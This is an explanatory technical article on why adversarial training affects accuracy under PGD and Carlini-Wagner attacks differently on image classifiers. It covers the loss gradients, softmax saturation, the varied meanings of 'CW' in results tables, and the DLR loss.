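# Why adversarial training can help more against PGD than against Carlini-Wagner attacks

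## What are PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and adversarial training?

Adversarial training is a way of making a neural network harder to fool. During training, an algorithm slightly alters each image to increase the network's error, and the network learns the correct label for the altered image. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, still call it the most effective defence among those supported by experiments rather than proofs. To measure how well it has worked, researchers attack the trained network and count the test images it still classifies correctly. Many results tables have one column headed PGD, for projected gradient descent, and another headed CW or C&W, after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. Some versions of adversarial training raise accuracy under PGD while accuracy under CW stays almost the same or falls. Explaining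 this requires knowing what each attack computes, which is not clear from the headings because researchers use "CW" for at least two rather different procedures.

### Images, logits and limits

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually too little for a person to notice, to make a classifier misclassify it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first reported them in image classifiers in 2013. Much of the later work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and deer. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, which software rescales to between 0 and 1.

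For each image the network computes one score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The network predicts the class with the highest logit. Cross-entropy loss and logit margin both measure how well it does on an image. The cross-entropy loss, which training normally reduces, is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the true class $y$. The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong classes, so a negative margin means an error.

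Suppose a network with three classes gives a picture of a cat the logits 4 for cat, 2 for dog and −1 for truck. Softmax turns these into 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. The cross-entropy is 0.13 and the margin is 2. If all three logits grow tenfold, the prediction stays the same and the margin becomes 20, but the probability of cat rises to within about two billionths of 1 and the cross-entropy drops almost to zero.

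Researchers limit the size of the attacker's change, which they measure with a norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single colour value. The L2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in L-infinity, which lets the attacker change all 3,072 colour values at once, each by up to 8 levels, or about 3% of its range. If every value changes by the full amount, the L2 norm is $8/255 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 1.74.

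*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines robust accuracy at this limit as the share of inputs whose prediction stays correct under any change of at most that size. Nobody can try every change, so papers report the share of test images still classified correctly after a stated attack. Since an attack may miss adversarial examples that exist, the reported figure is either equal to the true one or too high. This is why evaluators like to run several attacks, and why the public ranking RobustBench relies on AutoAttack, a standard set of four.

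Gradient masking is a common cause of inflated figures. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image alters the loss fastest. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), masked gradients do not usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples. A saturated softmax, as in the cat example with tenfold logits, can cause this. So can parts of a defence that are random or have no derivative, for which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients". The attack then stalls even though the adversarial examples still exist.

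### Projected gradient descent

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard form of PGD. The earlier fast gradient sign method takes one large step. PGD takes many small steps, returning to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. It runs as follows, where $\varepsilon$ is the limit on the perturbation, $\alpha$ is the step size and the network's weights are held fixed.

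1. Add a random number between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to each colour value, so that the search starts somewhere inside the permitted box around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image.
3. Move every colour value by $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Project: put any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the edge of the box, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
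5. Repeat from the gradient computation for a fixed number of steps.

Leaving out the random start, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss, $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of permitted changes and $\Pi$ for the projection. The procedure climbs the loss; the word "descent" in its name is correct only if one thinks of it as descending the negative of the loss. Because of the sign, a tiny gradient moves a colour value as far as a large one does. A gradient that the computer has rounded to exactly zero does not move it at all.

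For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 levels within the limit of 8, with 7 steps during training and 20 in their hardest test, which tables abbreviate to PGD-20. Twenty such steps can cover 40 levels and the box is only 16 levels wide, so the attack can cross the box and turn back. It can still miss a change that would fool the model, so careful evaluators restart it from several random points and count the image as misclassified if any run succeeds. On MNIST's handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps from one start, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts.

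"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports a search for better maxima that PGD might be missing, running it from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of test images. The end points lay far apart, but the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this the paper conjectures that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima, and that a network trained to resist PGD would resist all such attacks. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on cross-entropy losses, and an attacker who wants a wrong answer has no particular reason to maximize cross-entropy. Two altered images with the same cross-entropy can differ in whether the network classifies them correctly, because the loss depends on the true class's probability and not on how the rest is spread over the other classes.

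### Training as a minimum over a maximum

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The attacker picks the permitted change $\delta$ that makes the loss on one image as large as possible (the inner maximum), and the trainer picks weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average (the outer minimum). If that average were close to zero, hardly any permitted change could fool the network, whatever method an attacker used to find it.

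For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD on every image against the current weights, then updates the weights using the altered images and their true labels. Danskin's theorem justifies treating the PGD images as ordinary training data because, for smooth functions, the gradient at the inner maximum is a valid descent direction for the outer problem. The theorem's conditions do not quite hold here, since common network layers have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

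Adversarial training takes more computing time than normal training because each weight update needs several extra passes through the network. It also somewhat lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for a normally trained network of the same design. Its accuracy under PGD-20 was 45.8%.

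Every image counts equally in that average, and the inner loss is cross-entropy. "Ordinary adversarial training" will mean this version. Its inner step keeps raising the loss after the network has misclassified the image. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) argued in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* that this makes training needlessly hard, because images pushed far over the boundary get mixed in with those of another class. Their variant stops PGD at or shortly after the first error. Many later methods also keep the min-max structure but change the loss, the weighting of images or the labels.

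### The original Carlini-Wagner attack

The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack predates PGD training. Carlini and Wagner introduced it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016, published 2017) to test a defence called defensive distillation, whose inventors had reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defence trains a network on the softened outputs of another network, with all logits divided by a large constant, and then drops the division once the network is in use. To compensate for the division, the network learns to produce far larger logits. Carlini and Wagner found that the logits' absolute values summed to 482 on average, against 5.8 in an undefended network. Softmax then saturates, and the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero, which is a form of gradient masking. A month before introducing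 the CW attack, their short paper *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) had shown that shrinking the inputs to softmax, with two other small changes, was enough to make an existing attack succeed on 96.4% of images.

Their full attack begins with a target $t$, a wrong class that the attacker chooses in advance. The aim is the smallest change that makes the network predict $t$:

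$$\text{minimise } \mathcal{D}(x, x+\delta) \quad \text{such that } C(x+\delta) = t, \;\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a distance and $C$ the predicted class. Gradient methods cannot handle the condition on $C$ directly, so Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a penalty, a hinge on the logits $Z$ of the altered image $x'$:

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

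When another class has a higher logit than the target, $f$ is the difference between the highest logit and the target's. Once the target leads by $\kappa$, $f$ stays constant, so a larger lead doesn't lower it further. $\kappa$ therefore controls how confidently the network should misclassify the input. Carlini and Wagner set it to zero in their main experiments.

A second difficulty is that the altered image has to remain a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. Clipping after each step interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Building the clipping into the function creates flat regions where the search can get stuck. Carlini and Wagner avoided both problems with a change of variables, writing the altered image as $x' = \frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$, which lies in the valid range for any $w$. The L2 attack then solves

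$$\text{minimise over } w: \quad \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x')$$

The constant $c$ controls how much weight the attack gives to reaching the target class relative to staying close to the original image. If $c$ is too small, the distance term dominates and the image never changes class, and if it is too large, the attack succeeds but changes the image more than necessary. The best choice was usually the smallest $c$ that still succeeds. The attack finds it by binary search, trying 20 values of $c$ and running 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser for each. This takes 200,000 gradient steps for one image and one target, compared with 20 for PGD-20.

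Carlini and Wagner chose the hinge by comparing seven penalty functions on MNIST. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, did badly. With randomly chosen targets and the change of variables, it needed an average L2 change of 4.35, while the hinge needed 3.47. They traced the difference to $c$. The gradient of the cross-entropy penalty averaged about $2^{-20}$ around the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example, so a constant large enough to start the search was about a million times too large by the end. PGD does not balance a penalty against a distance, so it has no $c$, and its sign step discards the gradient's size. The finding therefore does not by itself imply that the margin is also the better loss for PGD.

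The Carlini-Wagner attack reached its target on every image, with and without defensive distillation. On undefended CIFAR-10 networks, the average L2 change was 0.17 for the easiest target, 0.33 for a random target and 0.51 for the hardest. Distillation roughly doubled these distances, to 0.36, 0.60 and 0.92. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the defence added almost nothing, and a change of 0.60 is still invisible in most photographs.

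The Carlini-Wagner attack also has versions for other norms. The L-infinity version replaces the distance with a penalty on every colour value that has changed by more than a threshold, and lowers the threshold by a tenth after each success. Penalising only the largest change had worked poorly because the search kept replacing one largest change with another.

Carlini later considered the Carlini-Wagner attack too complicated. In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"* (2022), he estimated that each refinement had improved the attack by around 5%, and he judged PGD simpler "and as a result, better". He also regretted not naming the attack, and the lack of a name may partly explain what happened to the label.

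### What "CW" means in a results table

Mądry and colleagues included a "CW" row in their own results, and their description of it is short: they took the loss function that Carlini and Wagner had suggested and optimised it with PGD. The chosen target, the search for the smallest change and the constant $c$ had all gone. What remained was the margin between logits, inside a fixed limit. Most later papers on adversarial training follow this usage, and "margin PGD" is a clearer name for it. The loss that the attack raises is, as *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) gives it,

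$$\max_{i \neq y} z_i(x') - z_y(x')$$

which is the logit margin with its sign reversed. It becomes positive exactly when the network errs.

Margin PGD is untargeted, since it accepts any wrong class, but each step targets only the current runner-up, the wrong class with the highest logit. If the runner-up for a cat picture is dog, the next step raises dog's logit relative to cat's. If deer then overtakes dog, the attack switches to deer. The runner-up is thus an implicit target that can change at every step, while the original Carlini-Wagner attack keeps the same target class throughout.

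Recent papers explain this in varying detail. Zhang and colleagues describe their column as the L-infinity version of C&W, optimised with 30 steps of PGD at 8/255. *MemLoss* (2025) describes it most plainly, as "PGD with CW loss". *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) lists PGD-20 and CW-20 with the same limit (8/255) and step size (2/255). The usage has also spread to models that combine images and text. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) tests with a Carlini-Wagner margin attack limited to 1/255.

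But some papers still use the older meaning. Khan and colleagues describe the C&W attack as minimising the size of the change together with a stand-in for the margin. *Ignition Phase* (2025) reports PGD at 8/255 alongside an untargeted L2 Carlini-Wagner attack with $c = 1$ and 100 steps, for which it states no distance limit. It also calls $c$ the confidence, which Carlini and Wagner write as $\kappa$. Readers cannot tell from the column heading which attack produced the number, so they have to check the appendix.

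An attack can be described by three separate choices. Its goal can be any wrong class or one chosen class, its loss can be cross-entropy or the margin, and it can either keep the change to the input within a fixed limit or search for the smallest change that succeeds.

| Attack | Goal | Loss | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy PGD (the usual "PGD") | Untargeted | Cross-entropy | Fixed limit |
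| Targeted PGD | Targeted | Cross-entropy | Fixed limit |
| Margin PGD (the usual "CW") | Untargeted | Margin | Fixed limit |
| Szegedy and colleagues' attack of 2013 | Targeted | Cross-entropy | Smallest change |
| Original Carlini-Wagner attack | Targeted | Margin | Smallest change |
| Untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack | Untargeted | Margin | Smallest change |

Both PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack can be targeted or untargeted. To aim PGD at a chosen class, the attacker lowers the cross-entropy for that class instead of raising it for the true class. The MNIST results of Mądry and colleagues include a "Targeted" row, and *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) runs a "PGD-target" attack at 8/255 alongside the usual untargeted one. Carlini and Wagner set untargeted attacks aside because they considered them a quicker but often less accurate alternative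 to trying every target and keeping the closest result. Their ImageNet table still includes untargeted attacks, with an average L2 change of 0.32, against 0.96 for random targets. Brendel and colleagues, in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), ran the Carlini-Wagner attack both ways on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues and found median distances of 3.24 untargeted and 4.79 targeted.

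Cross-entropy PGD and margin PGD differ only in the loss, apart from small mismatches in the number of steps. So when a defence does better in the PGD column than in the usual kind of CW column, which reports margin PGD, the difference is not direct evidence about targeted attacks. In the original table of Mądry and colleagues, the difference was small, with accuracy of 45.8% under 20 steps of cross-entropy PGD and 46.8% under 30 steps of margin PGD.

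### Why an attack with no limit gives no robust accuracy

With no limit on distance, an attacker can always succeed, even if that means turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats a success rate below 100% in an unlimited attack as a sign that someone has applied the attack incorrectly. The success rate doesn't measure the network's robustness, because the remaining accuracy should be zero for good and bad defences alike. The mean or median distance the attack needed is the informative measure.

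An accuracy above zero in such a column comes from the attack's settings. *Ignition Phase* fixes $c$ at 1 and runs the attack for 100 steps, so the images still classified correctly are those that the optimiser did not move across the decision boundary in 100 steps with that trade-off between distance and error. A larger $c$ or a longer run would lower the accuracy without any change to the network.

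An evaluator can compute robust accuracy from an attack's distances by setting a limit afterwards. For each test image $x$ the attack returns a distance $d(x)$, and the robust accuracy at limit $\varepsilon$ is the share of images with $d(x) > \varepsilon$. Images that the network misclassifies from the start have distance zero. One run gives the whole curve of accuracy against limit, as *Adversarial Pruning* (2024) points out, whereas PGD needs a separate run for each point. Any distance an attack finds is an upper bound on the smallest one, so a weak attack can overstate the network's robustness. On one MNIST network, the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack gave a median distance of 3.24, while Brendel and colleagues' own attack gave 1.15.

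Even then, the norm has to match. The L2 attack can put its whole change into a few pixels. An L2 change of 0.33 spread evenly over four colour values moves each by about 42 levels, well outside a limit of 8. Limits in different norms may also allow very different amounts of change. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* caps its Carlini-Wagner attack at an L2 distance of 4 and its PGD at 8/255 in L-infinity. No image within the PGD limit is more than 1.74 from the original in L2, so if both limits use pixel values from 0 to 1, the Carlini-Wagner attack can reach every image that PGD can, and many more. A lower accuracy in the CW column could then come entirely from the looser limit.

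## Which way does each attack's gradient point?

Cross-entropy PGD and margin PGD update the image by the same rule, so any difference between them must come from the gradients of their losses. Because both losses depend on the image only through the logits, each gradient is a weighted sum of the vectors $\nabla z_i$, where $\nabla z_i$ is the direction in pixel space that raises the logit of class $i$ fastest. The two attacks weight these vectors differently.

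### The weight on each class

It helps to write the cross-entropy loss in terms of the logits:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating the logarithm of the sum with respect to $z_j$ gives the softmax probability $p_j$. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the resulting gradient as

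$$\nabla \mathrm{CE} = (-1 + p_y)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla z_i$$

The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to $1 - p_y$, so the first term splits into one piece for each wrong class:

$$\nabla \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \left(\nabla z_i - \nabla z_y\right)$$

The bracket is the direction that raises class $i$ relative to the true class. An attacker targeting class $i$ with the loss $z_i - z_y$ would follow that direction. Cross-entropy PGD has no target, but it moves along a mixture of these directions for all the wrong classes, each weighted by the probability the network currently gives that class.

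The margin loss has a simpler gradient. If $r$ is the runner-up class, it is

$$\nabla z_r - \nabla z_y$$

and every other class has weight zero. Raising the runner-up's logit and lowering the true class's may require opposite changes to the same pixels, a conflict that matters for networks trained on smoothed labels.

A targeted attack with cross-entropy lowers $-\log p_t$ for the chosen class $t$. The same derivative of the log-sum gives the direction in which it moves:

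$$\nabla z_t - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j = \sum_{j \neq t} p_j \left(\nabla z_t - \nabla z_j\right)$$

Gradient descent on the targeted cross-entropy loss raises the logit of the target class $t$ relative to those of all other classes, with most weight on the most probable of them. Early in an attack, that is usually the true class $y$, so the direction is close to $\nabla z_t - \nabla z_y$.

For the cat picture with logits 4 for cat, 2 for dog and −1 for truck, the weights are as follows.

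| Attack | Weight on cat | Weight on dog | Weight on truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy PGD | −0.124 | +0.118 | +0.006 |
| Margin PGD | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Targeted PGD, aimed at truck | −0.876 | −0.118 | +0.994 |

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so multiplying all the weights by the same positive factor doesn't change its step. Dividing the weights for cross-entropy PGD by 0.124 gives a mixture of 95% dog and 5% truck, so here cross-entropy PGD moves in almost the same direction as margin PGD. The ratio of two classes' weights is the exponential of the difference between their logits, and the dog logit is 3 higher than the truck logit, so the dog weight is about 20 times the truck weight. Cross-entropy and the margin give clearly different directions only when several wrong classes have similar logits.

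With two classes, all three attacks take the same signed steps from the same starting point in exact arithmetic. The sum in the cross-entropy gradient has only one term, so the gradient is $(1 - p_y)(\nabla z_r - \nabla z_y)$, a positive multiple of the margin gradient. A targeted attack has only one possible target and moves along $p_y(\nabla z_r - \nabla z_y)$, which is also a positive multiple of the margin gradient.

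### Two points that the losses rank differently

With ten classes, the image with the highest cross-entropy in the permitted box may still be classified correctly. Suppose an attack can reach either of two altered images, A and B, and the true class has logit 1 in both. In A, the nine wrong classes all have logit 0.9. In B, one wrong class has logit 1.1 and the other eight have −3.

| | Point A | Point B |
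|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class | 0.109 | 0.444 |
| Cross-entropy | $\log(1 + 9e^{-0.1}) \approx 2.21$ | $\log(1 + e^{0.1} + 8e^{-4}) \approx 0.81$ |
| Margin loss | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Prediction | Correct | Wrong |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks A and fails, while one who maximises the margin loss picks B and succeeds. The true class has a much lower probability at A, but nine other classes share the probability it lost, and none has overtaken it.

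The two rankings can differ more as the number of classes, $K$, grows. If the network is right, the true class has a probability of at least $1/K$, so the cross-entropy is at most $\log K$. If the network is wrong, another class is at least as probable as the true one, so the true class has a probability of at most 1/2 and the cross-entropy is at least $\log 2$. For ten classes these bounds are 2.30 and 0.69, and the network could be right or wrong at any loss between them. For two classes the bounds coincide. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with two probability vectors. As the number of classes grows, the cross-entropy of the correctly classified point rises without limit, while that of the misclassified point stays bounded.

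Examples like these compare points but don't show that any network offers the attacker such a choice. Robey and colleagues also construct a network that does. It has two inputs and three classes, with logits $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. The original input $(0, -1)$ has logits 1, 0 and 0, and its true class is class 1. The attacker may move the input by up to 0.8 in L2 distance.

To raise class 2 relative to class 1, the attacker should move up and to the left, and to raise class 3, up and to the right. Classes 2 and 3 have equal probability, so the left and right components of the cross-entropy gradient cancel and the attack goes straight up. It ends at $(0, -0.2)$, where the logits are 0.2, 0 and 0, the network is still correct, and the cross-entropy is 0.97. Moving the same distance up and to the right gives logits of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57. The network then misclassifies the point, although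 the cross-entropy is lower, at 0.92. Random restarts do not help the cross-entropy attack, because the point straight above the original is the only local maximum.

This example depends on the shape of the limit. If the attacker could change each input by up to 0.8 separately, as under an L-infinity limit, the highest cross-entropy would be at the upper corners of the square, where the network misclassifies the input. A random start slightly off centre would lead PGD to one of them. The example proves that maximising cross-entropy can fail even when the optimisation is perfect, but it is little evidence of how often this happens at 8/255 on photographs. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, reported that cross-entropy and the margin do about equally well on most networks, with the margin slightly better on some.

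### Saturation

The cross-entropy gradient can also round to zero, as it did in networks trained with defensive distillation. Taking out the common factor separates its size from its direction:

$$\nabla \mathrm{CE} = (1 - p_y) \sum_{i \neq y} q_i \left(\nabla z_i - \nabla z_y\right), \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i}{1 - p_y}$$

The weights $q_i$ add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the targeted directions. The factor in front is the total probability the network assigns to the wrong classes. It shrinks to zero as $p_y$ approaches 1, which is what saturation means here. In the cat example, it is 0.124 with the original logits and about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ with logits ten times as large.

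Saturation hardly affects the targeted gradient. With the tenfold logits, the gradient of an attack aimed at truck has weights of almost exactly −1 on cat and +1 on truck. It fades only as $p_t$ approaches 1, when the attack has already succeeded. The margin gradient has weights −1 and +1 at any confidence.

In exact arithmetic, none of this would affect PGD's signed steps. But networks usually run on 32-bit numbers, which are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart just below 1. Once the true class's logit leads by about 17, the computed $p_y$ is exactly 1 and the weight on that logit is exactly zero. The wrong classes keep their tiny weights, so PGD still steps to raise their logits but no longer to lower the true one. If the lead grows further, those weights round to zero as well. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues,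 2025) reports that the exponential rounds to zero at a logit difference of about 103 for 32-bit numbers, 744 for 64-bit numbers and only 17 for 16-bit numbers.

This happens in practice. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which applies such attacks to voting, reports zero gradients at the softmax layer over 20 steps of PGD and attributes them to rounding in 32-bit and related number formats. Croce and Hein tested the effect on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published as a defence in 2019. The network classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly and 78.94% under cross-entropy PGD, with each of three step sizes and with or without momentum. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 40.22%.

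To test whether the size of the logits was the cause, they divided all the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 before computing the cross-entropy, then ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images with a perturbation limit of 0.031 (about 8/255). Dividing by a positive constant never changes a prediction, so all four versions are equally robust. Without the division, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD had almost no effect. When the constant was large enough, fewer entries were zero and the measured accuracy fell sharply.

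Yu and colleagues later attacked the same network with 100 steps for each loss. The network's accuracy was 79.12% under plain cross-entropy, 40.07% under the margin loss, and 40.15% under cross-entropy on rescaled logits. Rounding therefore accounts for nearly all of the 39-percentage-point difference between plain cross-entropy and the margin loss. The rescaled attack still used a mixture of targeted directions, so the mixture did not measurably weaken the attack on this network.

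Most adversarially trained networks are far less confident. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) examined 19 networks trained to be robust on CIFAR-10. Two had an average confidence of 0.948, two others had unusually low confidence, and the remaining 15 averaged 0.666. At that last confidence, the factor $1 - p_y$ is about a third, far too large to round to zero. When cross-entropy PGD underperforms on such a network, saturation is an unlikely reason, and the mixture of directions is a more plausible one.

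### Can a network hide its targeted gradients?

Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, argued that no defence can remove the gradients a targeted attack needs without also making the network impossible to train. They based this claim on the contrast between a vanishing untargeted gradient and a full-sized targeted one.

Katzir and Elovici started with defensive distillation, a defence that Carlini and Wagner had defeated. They trained a network to tell two MNIST digits apart, with and without distillation at a temperature of 30. Distillation made the logits roughly 15 times larger. It blocked the untargeted fast gradient sign method, but the targeted version succeeded. This surprised them, because they had expected targeted and untargeted attacks to be practically equivalent with only two classes.

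With two classes, the gradients of both attacks point in the same direction and differ only in size, by the factors $1 - p_y$ and $p_y$. In exact arithmetic the two attacks would have produced identical images, so rounding caused the whole difference. An untargeted attack on the margin loss also avoids the rounding, as does dividing the logits before the softmax, so targeting a class is one of several ways to get around distillation. Katzir and Elovici concluded instead that the Carlini-Wagner attack works because it is targeted. They stated that it has no untargeted variant, although Carlini and Wagner had reported untargeted results on ImageNet.

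Their own exception supports the explanation from rounding. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, an older method that changes two input features at a time, is targeted and yet fails against distillation. Katzir and Elovici attributed this to the part of the attack that lowers the true class's probability. But the part that raises the target's probability has the same trouble. The attack uses the gradient of $p_t$ itself, and

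$$\nabla p_t = p_t \,\nabla \log p_t$$

which vanishes when $p_t$ is tiny. The logarithm in the cross-entropy is what keeps a targeted gradient large.

Katzir and Elovici also wrote that distillation typically makes the targeted gradient several orders of magnitude larger. Their formula for the weight on the target's logit, $p_t - 1$, does not support this. In the cat example with truck as the target, that weight changes only from −0.994 to −1 when the logits grow.

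The step from distillation to all defences rests on an informal argument. Class order is arbitrary, and training needs a large gradient whenever the network is badly wrong. A targeted attack computes the loss as if the target were the correct label, just as retraining the network with swapped labels would. If the network can still learn, the argument goes, the gradient must be large, and the attacker can use it.

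Training and attacking, however, use different gradients. They share the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits, after which the chain rule continues differently:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} \nabla_\theta z_i, \qquad \nabla_x L = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} \nabla_x z_i$$

Training changes the weights $\theta$ using $\nabla_\theta z_i$, while an attack changes the image $x$ using $\nabla_x z_i$. If a network first rounds every colour value to one of a few coarse levels, its gradient with respect to the image is zero almost everywhere, but its weights still train normally. Many of the defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined in 2018 hid gradients with steps like this. The networks could still be trained, but they were not robust, because attackers found substitutes for the missing gradient.

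A defence can also work without hiding the gradient. A targeted attack fails if no permitted change to the image can make the target class score highest, however clear the gradient is. Ordinary adversarial training aims for this by making the logits respond less to small changes in the image. Katzir and Elovici were right that softmax with cross-entropy leaves the targeted gradient intact at the logits, but their conclusion about what defences can achieve does not follow from that.

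### From cross-entropy to the margin by scaling the logits

Croce and Hein divided the logits to avoid rounding. Multiplying them by a positive number $a$ has a different use, because it moves cross-entropy towards the margin. Dividing the result by $a$ keeps the values comparable:

$$\frac{1}{a}\,\mathrm{CE}(az) = \frac{1}{a} \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{a(z_i - z_y)}\Big)$$

Let $m$ be the margin loss, the runner-up's logit minus the true class's. The expression inside the logarithm has $K$ terms. The largest is $e^{a \max(0, m)}$, so the sum lies between that term and $K$ times that term. Taking logarithms and dividing by $a$ gives

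$$\max(0, m) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{a}\,\mathrm{CE}(az) \;\leq\; \max(0, m) + \frac{\log K}{a}$$

The gap between the bounds closes as $a$ grows, and the scaled loss tends to $\max(0, m)$. For points A and B it takes these values:

| $a$ | Point A | Point B | Higher loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.21 | 0.81 | A |
| 10 | 0.146 | 0.131 | A |
| 20 | 0.040 | 0.106 | B |
| 100 | 0.000004 | 0.100 | B |
| Limit | 0 | 0.1 | B |

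The order changes at $a \approx 11$, above which maximising the scaled cross-entropy selects the misclassified point. This is why evaluators could use multiplied logits to attack models trained with GAIRAT, a form of adversarial training that weights some images more than others.

The limit is flat wherever the network classifies correctly, which is where the attack has to start. For any finite $a$, the gradient there is not zero. As $a$ grows, its direction approaches that of the margin's gradient, because the relative weights $q_i$ concentrate on the runner-up. But the gradient also shrinks, and at a large enough $a$ it rounds to zero. To get the margin direction from cross-entropy, an attacker therefore has to scale the logits up enough to favour the runner-up, but not so much that the gradient rounds to zero.

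The rescaled loss that Yu and colleagues used on Atzmon's network handles this automatically. Before each step, it divides the logits by the difference between the two highest, treating that difference as a constant. The top two logits are then always 1 apart. On one large adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 67.96% under attack with plain cross-entropy, 66.70% with the margin loss and 65.96% with the rescaled cross-entropy. Yu and colleagues credit the improvement to smaller rounding errors. But rescaling also changes the gradient's direction. When the top two logits are less than 1 apart, it enlarges all differences and shifts weight towards the runner-up, so the experiment cannot separate the two causes. The rescaled loss also beat the margin loss, which suggests that keeping some weight on other classes can help.

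Very small logits distort the gradient in the opposite way. As $a$ approaches zero, all ten probabilities approach 1/10 and the gradient weights every wrong class equally, however far behind it is. Schwinn and colleagues found that a network by Jin and Rinard had logits close to zero. Under Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, the network's accuracy with cross-entropy was 52.34%, and it fell to 18.29% after they rescaled the logits. Equal weights cannot be the full explanation, because the margin loss puts all its weight on the runner-up and accuracy under it was still 47.78%. Schwinn and colleagues suspect that the loss changed too little from one step to the next.

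### The DLR loss

Croce and Hein wanted a loss that depends on the logits only as far as the prediction does. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the prediction unchanged, and so does multiplying them all by a positive constant. Cross-entropy is unaffected by the addition but not by the multiplication, and the same is true of the margin loss. Their Difference of Logits Ratio, or DLR, divides the margin loss by another difference of logits:

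$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_r - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $r$ is again the runner-up class, $\pi_1$ is the class with the highest logit and $\pi_3$ is the class with the third highest. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the loss, because the constant cancels within each difference. Multiplying every logit by a constant doesn't change it either, because the factor cancels between numerator and denominator. The cat picture has a DLR loss of $-2/5 = -0.4$, and multiplying its logits by ten gives $-20/50$, which is the same value. The loss is positive only when the network misclassifies the image. It is −1 at point A, the lowest value possible for any image, and about 0.02 at point B, so it ranks the two points in the same order as the margin does.

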